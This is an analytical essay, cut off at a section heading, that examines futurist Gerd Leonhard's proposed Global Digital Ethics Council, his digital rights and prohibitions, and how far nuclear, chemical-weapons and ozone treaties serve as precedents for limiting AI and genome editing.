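# Gerd Leonhard's Proposal for a Global Digital Ethics Council

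## Who is Gerd Leonhard, and why did he call for a global ethics council?

The futurist Gerd Leonhard proposed a Global Digital Ethics Council (GDEC) in his book *Technology vs. Humanity* (2016). This international body would define basic values and ground rules for a fully digitized society. Leonhard was chiefly concerned with artificial intelligence and human genome editing. He also worried about human augmentation, the use of devices, implants or biological changes to give people abilities beyond the ordinary human range. He has since repeated and altered the proposal, and by 2026 he was calling for a "Mission Control for Humanity" and a treaty modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970.

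Leonhard came from the music business. He was born in Bonn in 1961 and lives in Zurich, according to the biographical note in Müller's *Es ist für eine Regulierung der Superintelligenz nicht zu spät* (2025), an interview in a sponsored newspaper supplement. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he studied theology in Bonn, moved to the United States in 1982, attended the Berklee College of Music and worked for twelve years as a guitarist, composer and producer. He then founded LicenseMusic.com, an internet company he ran until 2002, and in 2005 co-wrote *The Future of Music*. He now heads The Futures Agency, which AIwire's *Ignore AI Fear Factor at Your Peril* (2018) describes as a consulting company. In *Interview with Gerd Leonhard and his New Book TECHNOLOGY vs. HUMANITY* (2016), Leonhard estimated that speaking made up 80% of his work that year. The client list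 in speakers.com's *Gerd Leonhard* includes Google, Siemens, Visa and the European Commission. In *Open letter to the Partnership on AI (take 2)*, addressed to the largest AI companies in January 2017, he disclosed that he had given keynotes and talks for "almost all" of them over the previous ten years. He did not mention fees, but he speaks professionally. Speaking for the companies he wants a check on gives him a hearing in Silicon Valley and a commercial stake in the subject.

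### A curve that doubles

Leonhard calls the book a manifesto rather than a guidebook. IAPP's *Book Review: Technology vs. Humanity*, written for privacy professionals, describes it similarly, as "not about providing answers." The book still contains an argument, most of which is in the prologue he released as a preview in July 2016.

Leonhard's first premise is that technology changes faster than people do. He calls technologies exponential when their power grows by repeated doubling, and he thinks most important fields now behave this way. In his words, "Technology grows exponentially, while humans (hopefully, I would add) remain linear." If both start at 1, and at each step technology doubles while people add one, then after ten steps technology is at 1,024 and people are at 11.

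| Step | Technology (doubling) | People (adding one) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 |

Technology doubles with each step, reaching 2ⁿ after *n* steps, while people advance by one, reaching *n* + 1. Hardly anyone would notice a difference during the first two steps. In 2016 Leonhard put the world "at a relative performance level of around four in most fields", so the next step would take it to eight, where someone used to even steps would expect five. Earlier doublings, from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.04 to 0.08, had been too small to see, and he feared that later ones would be too large to understand or control. He uses "four" for the period in between, when people can see the change and still do something about it.

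Leonhard does not explain how he arrived at the figure, or say what he is counting, in what unit or from what year. A steady doubling also has no special point, because every value is twice the one before, and a different unit could put 2016 at 0.04 or 400. If that year was special, the reason must lie in how much change people can absorb, and he offers no measure of that. He also used the number loosely. By August 2016 he was saying that technology had gone "beyond '4'" in almost every sector, and warning of a move from 4 to 128 in six steps, though it takes only five doublings.

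His two examples also imply very different rates of change. Electric cars, he writes, went from a range of under 50 miles to more than 300 in seven years, and the price of sequencing a human genome fell from about $10 million in 2008 to about $800 in 2016. Taken at face value, the cars' range doubled about two and a half times, or once every 32 months, while the sequencing price halved nearly fourteen times, or once every seven months. It is hard to see how fields changing at such different speeds could all be "at four" and all be due for eight next. The car figures also give only a start and an end, so they fit a steady gain of about 36 miles a year just as well as they fit a doubling.

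The premise rests on Moore's law, the 1965 prediction that the computing power available at a given cost would double every eighteen to twenty-four months. An essay on Edge, the online science magazine, points out that this was an insight, not a physical law, and that the pace has been slowing. Leonhard concedes that physics may stop chips from getting much smaller, but writes that "technological progress in general" still follows the law, which is a large extension of a prediction about computing power. Even *Adapting to exponential futures*, the consultancy Egon Zehnder's pitch for exponential thinking, begins by telling executives to separate the technologies that improve linearly from those that improve exponentially.

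Leonhard makes a second leap, from machines to their effects on people, when he asserts that unintended consequences "will grow exponentially as well." They might, but a chip can double in power while the number of hospitals that use it, or of workers it displaces, rises slowly, because people have to buy it, learn to use it and get legal approval. Doubling in some measures of technology does not show that all technology doubles, still less that its social effects do.

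### Why someone else should set the rules

The next premise is that separate technologies combine. Leonhard asks the reader to imagine cheap sequencing combined with cloud computing and AI, with the genomes of two billion people stored in one place and machines searching them for cures. Medicine might gain enormously, and people with money might buy much longer lives while others still could not afford malaria pills. A drug regulator would see one part of this and a data-protection office another. Leonhard does not make this point about regulators himself, but the premise explains better than the doubling why anyone would want one general council instead of a separate regulator for each industry.

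AI may also improve itself. If engineers can build a machine with an IQ of 500, he asks, what would stop them from building one with an IQ of 50,000? The number is rhetorical, since IQ scores rank people against each other and mean nothing at that height, but he used it again with Müller in 2025. By then he wanted regulation, especially of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most or all of the intellectual work that people can do. In 2016 he relied on this premise much less. He wrote that self-improving superintelligence was "not yet on the immediate horizon" and turned to problems that already existed, namely constant tracking, the loss of anonymity and identity theft. Readers who doubt the intelligence explosion can therefore still accept the rest of his argument.

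Leonhard's moral premise is that "technology does not have ethics but a society without ethics is doomed." He argues that machines may one day read human values and even imitate them, but that they have no stake in the world because they do not live in it as people do. In the August 2016 interview, he added that he did not think machines should have ethics even if engineers could supply them. This view rules out the alternative of building good values into the systems and leaves ethics entirely to people. He calls this human responsibility digital ethics, which means putting human happiness and the flourishing of society ahead of whatever technology makes possible.

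Leonhard does not trust markets to decide which technologies may be developed and used, because replacing people with technology is too profitable. He cites the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who put the market for longer lives at $3.5 trillion. Leonhard does not trust the great powers either, with the United States and China already in what he calls a technological arms race. He calls whoever makes these decisions "mission control for humanity," and warns against letting Silicon Valley or the most powerful nations end up in that position just because it brings in revenue. Venture capitalists, stock markets and the military, he argues, should not be "running the show on their own."

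So someone else must set the rules, or at least share in setting them. In a passage from chapter 10 of the book, reprinted in *New podcast*, Leonhard (2019) gives this task to the council, which is to supply "a compass, not a map." The step from "not those people alone" to "a new global council" is the weakest in the argument, because parliaments, courts and national regulators also exist. Leonhard himself had more than one institution in mind. At a London event in September 2016, he recommended something like a "Humanity Protection Agency", modelled on the American Environmental Protection Agency, as the event's host recounts in dw2 (2016), *Two cheers for "Technology vs. Humanity"*. The American agency can enforce binding rules, whereas an advisory body can only publish recommendations. In the passage proposing the council, Leonhard does not specify which of the two it would be.

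Leonhard uses another pair of numbers to convey urgency. He puts the world at "the 90/10 point", where 90% of what technology makes possible could turn out well for humanity and 10% may already be troublesome. He would like to reach 98/2, and fears that the bad share could quickly grow to 50% or more if people do not agree on what they want technology for. Again he gives no method. Possibilities cannot be counted, and a single engineered virus might outweigh a great many convenient apps. A month later he described the 10% as a "concern / discomfort" rate among people worried about privacy, addiction and similar problems. A survey could measure that, but he cites none. The two figures are best read as an expression of his outlook, which is mostly hopeful but mindful that the harmful share could grow.

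Much of Leonhard's case holds even if not all technologies improve exponentially. Companies would still profit from technologies that harm others, those technologies would still combine in ways that cross regulators' jurisdictions, and people would still be making decisions about them, usually without having been asked to. Even linear progress can move faster than legislation. But without exponential growth, Leonhard cannot claim that 2016 was the moment to act, or that waiting a few more years would do much more harm than earlier delays had.

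The sharpest early criticism came from the blogger dw2, a transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to move beyond present human limits). dw2 accepted that technological change is accelerating and welcomed the idea of a protection agency, but rejected Leonhard's picture of the humanity it would protect. People are creative and unpredictable, dw2 argued, but also short-sighted, tribal and vengeful, and when powerful weapons are available, those faults may be the greater danger. If drugs, genetic choices or software could make people kinder and wiser, then preserving human nature as it is would be a mistake. dw2 cited the bioethicist Leon Kass, who warned in 1978 that in-vitro fertilisation put "the humanness of our human life" at stake, and thought the happy families since then had answered his fears. The success of IVF doesn't show that other technologies will turn out well, but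 the objection still matters for the council, because two people who both want one may want it to protect opposite things.

### From the 2014 talk to the open letters

Leonhard had been asking who should decide ethical questions about technology for some time before he proposed a council. He gave a talk on digital ethics at TEDxBrussels on 1 December 2014 (Leonhard, 2015), reportedly to an audience of 2,000 (podcast.show, 2016). The fullest written account is *Digital ethics and our future in a connected world*, from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. Leonhard called it a very good summary in *Good review of my TedX talk on Digital Ethics*. He described a chip in the body that reports on its owner's health to both the doctor and the insurer, and asked whether that was disturbing or useful. He then asked who should decide. He presented governments as having a poor record,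 quoting the heads of the FBI and of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, arguing against strong privacy. He said only that it "depends on who it is" when he turned to Facebook and the other platforms. He argued that the question about a technology was now "why and who and when" rather than whether people could build it.

In answer, he offered three rules, which he credited to the World Future Society: humans should not become technology, AI should not dominate them, and they should not fabricate new creatures. CORDIS mentions no body to uphold these rules. In an interview thirteen months later, *Technology Could Bring Heaven on Earth, or Create Hell* (Pellissier, 2016), Leonhard said he wanted "rules, social contracts, treaties and regulations" to counterbalance data technologies, and that the best future might often mean not deploying a tool at all. He did not propose an institution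 until the book, later that year.

Leonhard soon took his case to the companies. In September 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had announced the Partnership on AI, a joint body meant to make AI benefit people and society. On 26 October, WIRED's British site published Leonhard's first open letter, addressed to the researchers behind the partnership. He welcomed the partnership and hoped it would open a broader discussion of "the global ethics of the digital age", but complained that data had made the researchers' employers more powerful than oil companies, with far less oversight.

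The second letter, in January 2017, followed Apple's decision to join and was more pointed. Leonhard asked whether the companies would accept responsibility for the consequences of their inventions, and whether they would forgo "some serious profits" when a project might do too much harm. He also asked how they would make sure that AI served human flourishing, where they stood on transhumanism, and what they thought nobody should automate. He restated the warning from his book as a question, "Who is 'mission control for humanity'?" He suggested that the companies' next phase might require a code of digital ethics, and closed by urging them to turn digital ethics into "a global bill of rights".

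These are mostly requests for good intentions. The letter sets no deadline for the companies to reply, names no practice they should stop, and proposes no outsider to check on them. It is also in tension with the book, where Leonhard argued that profit-seeking companies could not be left to decide such things. In the letter, he invited those same companies to become stewards of humanity. He could consistently want both outside rules and better corporate conduct until they came, and in 2018 AIwire still described his digital ethics as controls imposed "either by government fiat or voluntary corporate action". But he did not mention a Global Digital Ethics Council in the letter, which would have been the natural place to ask the richest firms in the field to back one.

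## What would the council do, who would sit on it, and what rules would it start from?

Leonhard described the council at least four times between 2016 and 2019, and its job changed from one description to the next. In the book, the council would mostly write down a set of "bottom-line digital ethics", open enough not to hold back innovation and strong enough to protect "our humanness". Leonhard also wanted to keep human well-being at the top of the world's agenda as machine thinking spreads, but he did not explain how a council that defines values would achieve this. He did not name any members.

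Two years later, in *Wake Up, Damned Of The Earth!* (2018), Leonhard and Tim Renner suggested members for a European council. Renner was a music producer and Social Democrat who had served as Berlin's state secretary for culture. The two proposed scientists and researchers from across the political spectrum, together with philosophers, authors, "thought-leaders" and artists. The members would keep up a public debate about the limits within which exponential technologies should develop, and would publish recommendations for governments and businesses. These recommendations could later form the basis of global agreements.

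The essay partly explains why they chose these people. They argue that scientists follow their curiosity and businesses want profit, so thinking about human benefit is not really part of either job. They trust career politicians little more, and they look back fondly on Germany's short-lived Pirate Party, which for a while raised hopes that artists, philosophers and troublemakers might take charge. Scientists still get seats on the council, but companies, lawyers, trade unions and patients' groups do not, although "thought-leaders" could include almost anyone.

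Also in 2018, at a conference held by the data-storage company NetApp, Leonhard described a body with a very different job. It would examine new AI as companies began to sell it, and consider its purpose, its possible benefits and whether to allow it. He wanted the body to build on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. AIwire reported that he had discussed the proposal with the European Commission.

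In January 2019, Leonhard returned to the idea of a global council in *World Leaders at Davos Call for Global Rules on Technology*, proposing that it start nationally, then go EU-wide, then global. He did not say which country should go first. That March, in an interview excerpted in Petervan's *Digital Ethics* (2019), he suggested that Dubai might set up a council.

| Version | Task | Members | Powers | Reach |
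|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 book | Define basic values and ground rules | Not specified | Not specified | Global |
| 2018 essay with Renner | Debate in public and publish recommendations | Scientists, philosophers, authors, artists | Advice only | European, as a basis for global agreements |
| 2018 NetApp talk | Review AI products as they reach the market | Not specified | Perhaps a veto | European, by implication |
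| January 2019 post | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | National, then EU-wide, then global |

### Advising and approving

A council that publishes recommendations is a different institution from one that decides which products people may sell. An advisory council can choose its subjects and spend a year on each, and governments can ignore it if it gets something wrong. A dozen philosophers, scientists and artists might do this well, and it would not cost much.

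A body that approves products cannot choose its subjects, because it has to answer every company that wants to sell one. It needs a law that defines which products it covers, a standard of evidence, deadlines, and engineers who can test what companies submit. It also needs an appeals process, since a refusal could cost a company a fortune. While an adviser can write that AI should not manipulate voters, an approver has to decide, with the company's lawyers present, whether a particular advertising system does, and artists and philosophers have no obvious advantage in making that decision.

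Leonhard's own example shows how hard the second job would be. He told the NetApp audience that such a body might take up problems like Facebook's part in the 2016 American election. He thought the trouble was that the advertising system had worked exactly as Facebook designed it, not that anyone had hacked Facebook or that its managers were criminals. But a reviewer who looked at Facebook when it came to market in 2004 would have seen a website for students. To catch the problem, reviewers would have needed the power to reopen the case more than ten years later, and Leonhard mentions no such power.

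Leonhard sometimes blurs the line between recommending guidelines and determining them, even in a single sentence. In *We need to dial down the fear*, an interview with the Swiss telecoms company Swisscom, he described the European council as "a committee of the wise", a council of elders that "determines the guidelines" and leads the way for politicians. A council that determines guidelines has more authority than one that recommends them, unless politicians can still reject them.

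Leonhard does not say how many members the council would have, who would appoint or pay them, or how long they would serve. The source of their pay matters because the group's purpose, as he put it in Dubai, is to "look beyond the money". He gives no voting rule. If every member had a veto, the council would agree on very little, and if a majority could decide, outvoted countries would have a reason to ignore it. He also provides no means of enforcement. In 2018 he himself asked, in Singularity Weblog's *Gerd Leonhard on AI and Digital Ethics*, whether the world needed a global council on AI "and if so, how would we realize it?"

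Leonhard might have answered these questions in the short report on the council that his post of 26 January 2019 promised for "the coming weeks", but the report does not seem to have appeared. The post's German edition, *Weltpolitiker in Davos fordern globale Regeln für die Technologie* (Leonhard, 2019), last changed on 18 February, still has the promise and no link to a report. In April, a colleague's guest post, *Ethics as a strategic business asset?* (Gerd Leonhard, 2019), mentioned his campaign for the council but no report. By February 2020, Leonhard (2020) was sending readers to a film instead. His page of links on the subject, *Digital Ethics*, also offers a film on the council.

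### Five rights

Leonhard put more work into the rules than into the institution. The book has two drafts the council could start from, a list of five human rights and a list of fifteen things that "we shall not" do. He suggests that the rights might form part of a "Digital Ethics Manifesto". Leonhard, in *Five new human rights for the Digital Age*, gives them in a slightly modified version:

1. **The right to remain natural.** People must be able to work, shop, use public services and take part in society without technology on or inside their bodies.
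2. **The right to be inefficient**, where inefficiency "defines our basic humanness". Online diagnosis may become much cheaper than a visit to the doctor, but it should not become the only approved way to get a diagnosis.
3. **The right to disconnect.** People must be able to switch off communications and tracking. Leonhard foresees employers who require constant connection, and drivers who become liable for "unauthorized disconnection" of their cars.
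4. **The right to be anonymous**, as long as this harms nobody and infringes on nobody's rights. He accepts that banking needs identification, but wants protected spaces for political opinions, personal pictures and medical advice.
5. **The right to employ people instead of machines.** Companies that do so should not suffer for it. Governments could give them tax credits, or tax companies that replace large numbers of employees, and spend the money on retraining.

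The last of these rights belongs to employers. A worker whose company prefers a robot has no claim to the job and can only hope that taxes will make the robot less attractive. This is the only right for which Leonhard suggests a mechanism. The lawyer Eric Sinrod thought the marketplace would probably not embrace the rights on its own, because competition and cost savings would decide. If government support ensured that companies lost nothing by employing humans, he thought "there may be a chance". The other four rights need government support too. A right to disconnect, for example, does little for an employee until a law stops the employer from firing people who use it.

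The list of rights changed over time. In slides for a festival in Pisa in October 2019, Leonhard (2019) cut it to three: the rights to disconnect, to refuse augmentation and to be inefficient. He dropped the rights to anonymity and to employ people, but another slide still included an automation tax, followed by a question mark.

### Fifteen prohibitions

The second list, from *The 15 "We shall not" statements from my latest book*, is longer and stricter. Leonhard doesn't group the statements, but they fall roughly into four subjects. The numbers used here are from his list.

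| Subject | What "we shall not" do |
|---|---|
| Human nature | Require people to become technology (1); alter human nature by making new creatures (3); augment people until the line between man and machine disappears (4); reduce human flaws just to suit technology (10); demand that people be exponential (14) |
| Control | Let technology govern people (2); let machines empower themselves and get around human control (5); hand essential democratic functions to machines (8); require robots to make moral decisions, or equip them to challenge ours (13); mistake a clean algorithm for human reality, or give technology undue power because it pays (15) |
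| Surveillance | Replace trust with tracking (6); seek total surveillance for the sake of total security (7) |
| Culture and daily life | Replace real-life culture with simulations (9); try to abolish mistakes, mystery, accidents and chance (11); make technology whose primary goal is addiction (12) |

Statements 1 to 3 closely follow the rules that Leonhard credited to the World Future Society in his 2014 talk. Statement 5 would probably have the largest consequences: "We shall not empower machines to empower themselves, and thereby circumvent human control." This could forbid machines from improving themselves at all, or only from doing so in ways that escape supervision. The first reading would stop much ordinary research, while the second would leave developers to argue that their supervision was good enough.

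Other statements go further than Leonhard could have meant. Statement 13 forbids engineers to build technology that challenges human decisions, which would rule out a car that brakes when its driver fails to see a pedestrian. The car also conflicts with statement 11, which opposes using technology to predict and prevent accidents. Software that spots cancer early conflicts with statement 11 too, yet Leonhard (2021), in *Too much of a good thing can be a very bad thing*, lists it among the benefits of pooling health data.

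The statement on addiction is too narrow. It applies only to technology made "with the primary goal of generating addiction", and any social media company can reply that its primary goal is to sell advertising. By Leonhard's own account, Facebook did its damage without anyone intending it, so the statement would probably not cover the company he criticises most. He also does not say whether "we" means governments, companies or everyone.

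Leonhard anticipated much of this. Before the list, he warns that the statements may prove "overly simplified, idealistic, impractical, utopian, incomplete, and controversial", and he offers them only to start a discussion. That is a fair defence of a first draft. But he also proposed a council to turn such drafts into ground rules, so the next question is how much these statements would help it settle an actual dispute.

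### A headset as a condition of work

Leonhard feared that employers would first demand special glasses or helmets and then make implants a "non-negotiable condition of employment". For example, a warehouse company might make every worker wear an augmented-reality headset that shows the way to the next shelf and records where the wearer is looking. A year later, it might replace the headset with a brain implant that does the same thing faster.

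The implant question is easy to answer because the right to remain natural would let a worker refuse the implant and keep the job. Statement 1, which opposes requiring people to become technology, supports the same answer.

The headset is a harder case. The right covers technology worn on the body as well as inside it, and in the modified version Leonhard added technology used "with" the body, which could include a barcode scanner. Employers are right to insist that welders wear visors and divers wear breathing equipment. The council would have to separate equipment that protects workers from equipment that upgrades or monitors them, and one headset may do all three. The right to disconnect would presumably let workers switch off the tracking during a break. Leonhard does not say whether they could do so in the middle of a shift, when the same signal shows a forklift driver where they are.

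Now suppose the company makes the implant voluntary but pays people who have it 30% more. Nobody has to accept it, so the right to remain natural seems to be satisfied, although a worker with rent to pay may not feel very free to refuse. The right to be inefficient might help, since Leonhard objects to penalising people who turn down the efficient option in medicine, but the company would answer that it is paying for extra work. The right to employ people instead of machines does not help, because a rival that hires only workers without implants is competing against other people rather than robots, and so gets no tax credit.

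Medical implants make the rules even less clear. A right to refuse implants would not harm a worker who already has a cochlear implant, which lets some deaf people hear. But if a job requires hearing an alarm, and a deaf applicant could hear it only with an implant, the employer is in effect requiring the implant. In a warehouse, the company could install flashing lights. Other jobs may have no such alternative, and the council would then have to choose between the right to refuse an implant and the safety rule.

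Leonhard distinguishes restoring an ability from enhancing one. In an interview reported by Lawless in *Staying Human in the Face of Limitless Technology*, he said that someone who loses both legs in a car accident should of course be able to have prostheses, but that giving up healthy legs for better ones is "probably not good, and who would decide? That's Supreme Court material." The distinction is a reasonable place to start, although an artificial leg fitted after an accident may one day be faster than the original. Statement 4 also goes further than the right to remain natural, which protects people who do not want augmentation, because it would forbid some augmentation to people who want it. When Leonhard asked who should decide, he thought of a court, which would need a law to apply. An advisory council could only help to draft that law.

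### Whose ethics?

Cultures disagree about ethics, which is an obvious objection to any global list of values. NetApp's Emily Miller raised it in the same interview, saying that societies see these technologies differently. Leonhard replied with the example of the legs, which shows that single cases can be hard but does not address disagreement between societies. In the January 2019 post he even quoted Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, whose remarks give the objection some support. She had told the Davos meeting that neither the American nor the Chinese approach would suit Europeans, and that she had yet to see a global architecture for these questions.

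He has two better answers elsewhere. In the book, he separates ethics from religion, citing the Dalai Lama's remark that everybody has ethics and only some people have religion, and the writer Arthur C. Clarke's view that the basis of morality is simple. An AI-made summary on his website, Gerd Leonhard (2025), more cautiously calls fundamental ethical values "somewhat universal". His other answer, in the 2021 essay, is that countries should agree only on the "lowest common denominator", such as a ban on weapons that kill without human supervision, or on face recognition for "dubious commercial purposes". The weapons ban is at least clear, but countries could sign the face recognition ban and still disagree about which purposes are dubious.

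The best evidence on whether core values differ between regions comes from *Narratives of Digital Ethics* (2024), by Wendehorst, Eitenberger and colleagues. It reports on AGIDE, a project the Austrian Academy of Sciences ran with ten other national academies. Between October 2022 and November 2023 the researchers interviewed 75 experts in 28 countries about digital ethics and held three workshops. They found "a remarkable consistency in core values", including justice, dignity and privacy, though they had expected people in different regions to emphasise different values.

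People differed in what they meant by these words and in the stories they told about them, including who is in danger, from whom, and what should happen next. The same values can lead to different policies in what the researchers call the "GDPR" story, named after the EU law, and the "Silicon Valley" story. For example, several experts described a Western idea of freedom in which individuals choose what to do with their own data. In more community-minded settings, one person's data may also reveal things about relatives and neighbours, so the choice does not belong to that person alone. For many Indigenous communities, freedom means that the community controls its data without outside interference.

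The sample limits the study's conclusions. The researchers conducted every interview in English and found many of the experts through academies and other experts, which they acknowledge may have favoured a small international "bubble". Such people read the same documents and attend the same conferences, so they may agree with each other more than other people from their countries would. The sample also included few younger people. The study shows that specialists from many countries share a vocabulary of values, but it doesn't show that humanity as a whole does.

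Even so, it supports about half of what Leonhard needs. A council could probably agree on a short list of values, and Wendehorst and colleagues themselves describe existing ethics principles as "the smallest common denominator", which is close to Leonhard's own phrase. Agreeing on his drafts would be harder because they are much more specific. His right to anonymity belongs to an individual, and a council would have to decide what it means for genetic data that a family shares. Statement 4 relies on a "clear distinction between man and machine". Some of the experts said that in Shinto and Māori thought all things have a spirit or life force, which may include robots, so that distinction may look less obvious in Japan or New Zealand than in Zurich. dw2's transhumanist objections showed that some people in London question it too.

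The findings give some support to starting nationally, as Leonhard proposed in 2019, because national councils could work out what privacy or freedom requires in each country before anyone tried to write a global text. But the councils might also grow attached to their own answers, which would make the global text harder to write.

### Who speaks for the people affected?

In a 2018 article with the same title as Leonhard's book, *Technology vs. Humanity*, the British group The Alternative UK welcomed his call for ethics but thought it "crucial" that a council represent the people whose lives AI will change. The group, which holds local events on political questions, wanted the conversation to start in local communities. It gave as an example an event it had held in Brighton on virtual reality and empathy.

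Leonhard and Renner wanted the council to run a public debate and to have members from across the political spectrum. In 2021 Leonhard added that the response to technology should be "fair and democratic". But a debate doesn't give the public a vote, and members with different politics can still have similar jobs and incomes. Renner and Leonhard also complained that many people do not understand, or do not care, who shapes their future. If they are right, that supports having a council that leads the public, which is what Leonhard's "council of elders" sounds like.

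The Alternative UK does not explain how a local meeting in Brighton would produce a rule that binds a company in California. The council could still reserve seats for people with direct experience of a technology, or be required to consult them before it publishes anything. The workers and people who already have implants would know things about the warehouse dispute that a philosopher would not, but Leonhard's lists of members include neither group.

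## Do nuclear treaties and his other precedents support the plan?

Leonhard argues from history that people can agree to hold a technology back. In 2018, Renner and Leonhard pointed to international "moratoria" on chemical and nuclear weapons and called for "socially and legally binding frameworks" on AI, particularly AGI, and on human genome engineering. In 2021, Leonhard cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had taken two nuclear bombs and almost 25 years of work. In an interview for the company Westernacher, titled *Gerd Leonhard*, he said that nobody should "wait for the bomb before we start talking about the bomb," and that people had also agreed on at least basic rules for genetic engineering.

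His fullest list of precedents is in *Announcing my new film* (2026), which accompanies a new edition of his film "Look Up Now". He writes that humanity can "hit the pause-button" and has done so with human genome editing, cloning and nuclear weapons. He also credits the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, with saving the atmosphere. These cases differ a good deal in how strict the rules are and whether anyone checks compliance.

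| Precedent | What it restricts | Binding? | Who checks | Who stayed outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT (in force 1970) | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states | Yes | International inspectors | India, Israel and Pakistan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | Making, holding or using chemical weapons | Yes | International inspectors | Egypt and North Korea, among others; Israel signed but did not ratify |
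| Montreal Protocol (1989) | Making and using ozone-destroying chemicals | Yes | States report their own figures; customs officers police trade | Nobody |
| Human cloning | Creating cloned babies, and in some countries cloned embryos | Only national and some European rules | National authorities | 34 states voted against the UN's 2005 declaration |
| Heritable genome editing | Starting pregnancies with edited embryos | Only national and some European rules | National authorities | No global treaty exists to join |

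### The nuclear bargain

The NPT treats countries unequally. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty let them keep their arsenals. They promised not to help anyone else get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gave up the right to build one and in return gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

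Inspections make the bargain credible. A treaty member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors measure it, compare it with the plant's records, and leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If material goes missing, the agency can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone itself. It can also miss violations, as it did in Iraq, a treaty member whose secret weapons programme inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and each country decides whether to accept it.

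The NPT was at most a partial pause. It did not stop countries that already had nuclear weapons from building more, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing until the mid-1980s. A literal NPT for AGI would let the first few countries to build AGI keep it, provided they shared useful AI with everyone else, but Leonhard wants nobody to build it, at least for now. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for that, since it bans the weapons for every member and lets one member demand an inspection of another. But it came into force 82 years after the first large gas attacks of the First World War, whereas in 2021 Leonhard gave the world "ten short years" to agree on rules and put them into practice.

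### Code is easier to write than a bomb is to build

Leonhard conceded in 2021 that "it's a lot harder to build a nuclear bomb than to write code." He meant that there was less time, but the difference also weakens his precedent. The NPT works as well as it does partly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be counted, whereas anyone with a copy of a program can make another.

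Nuclear specialists raised this and other objections in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others were calling for an IAEA for AI. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson (2023) summarise the critics' case that AI spreads more easily than nuclear technology, that it is less clear how AI could cause a disaster, and that nuclear governance grew out of crises and failed attempts. Some critics also thought that American efforts to contain nuclear technology had done more than cooperation to limit its spread. Backovsky and Bryson accept most of this history, but reply that the IAEA is one of the most effective international organisations, and that the differences between the technologies may matter less for governance than they seem to. This only partly answers the critics, because the IAEA's success in tracking nuclear material doesn't show that an agency could track copies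 of a program.

Scher (2025) offers a better answer in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, arguing that inspectors could track AI chips much as they track nuclear material. The paper presents a draft treaty from work with colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Training a powerful model takes thousands of specialised chips. An Nvidia H100, one such chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a fair-sized town and is hard to hide. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the essential part of these chips. Inspectors could record what leaves the factories, and treaty members could demand a visit to any site they suspected.

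Scher acknowledges that small data centres would be much harder to find and that methods for checking what a chip is computing are at an early stage. Scher also notes that private companies build AI, whereas governments own nuclear weapons, that the same improvements that make AI more useful can make it more dangerous, and that people do not yet agree that it is dangerous. Scher uses the older treaties only to show that governments have done similar things before, which is a more modest claim than Leonhard's and easier to defend.

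### A cap on chips

Leonhard himself moved towards regulating hardware in November 2025, when he told Müller in the sponsored supplement to the Swiss newspaper NZZ that a law could cap the performance of the chips that make superintelligence possible. He compared this with nuclear power, saying that nobody may use a reactor for civilian purposes if it produces a certain kind of plutonium.

The NPT contains no such rule. All ordinary uranium-fuelled reactors produce plutonium, and how well it suits a weapon depends largely on how long the operators leave the fuel in. Inspectors therefore keep track of the fuel and let the reactor run. The closest precedent for Leonhard's rule is probably the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran agreed to redesign its reactor at Arak to make much less plutonium. That deal applied only to Iran, and the United States abandoned it three years later.

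If the cap applies to each chip, developers could also get around it by connecting more of the slower chips, at extra cost. Scher's draft instead limits the total computation used to train a model, and sets the monitoring threshold at around eight H100s or their equivalent, which cost roughly $200,000 to $300,000. Developers could still get more out of the same hardware by finding better algorithms, so the draft also bans AI research. Scher calls the difficulty of verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points. Leonhard suggested the cap only as an example and did not say what the limit should be, who would set it, or what would happen to chips already in use.

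### Why the ozone treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol is the most successful of his precedents. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Substitutes already existed for some uses, chemical companies were developing more, and governments tightened the timetable as the substitutes improved. Most people gave up very little, because refrigerators with new coolants still kept food cold.

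The treaty also barred members from trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join lost suppliers and customers. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply and, from the early 1990s, money from a fund that richer members paid into. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Leonhard doesn't discuss any of this, though some of it would help him. Because so few factories make advanced AI chips, treaty members could refuse to sell them to countries outside the treaty. He would also allow a substitute for AGI. In *AI Futures*, his slides from July 2024, he approves of "intelligent assistance", accepts AI with conditions, and writes "AGI: NO, unless". He told Müller that AI should be allowed as a tool. Narrow systems that find tumours or forecast the weather would then substitute for AGI, as new coolants did for CFCs.

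But a coolant only had to do one job, while AGI is commercially attractive because it could do nearly all of them. Leonhard told Westernacher that AI might multiply world output by ten, and nobody expected anything like that from CFCs. Scher puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when governments signed the protocol, and Nvidia's stock at $4 trillion in 2025. That 400-fold gap exaggerates the difference because it compares a market with the value of a company. Scher's rough guess is that the AI industry is about thirty times larger than the CFC industry was, so far more investors would still lose money from a ban.

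### Cloning and edited babies

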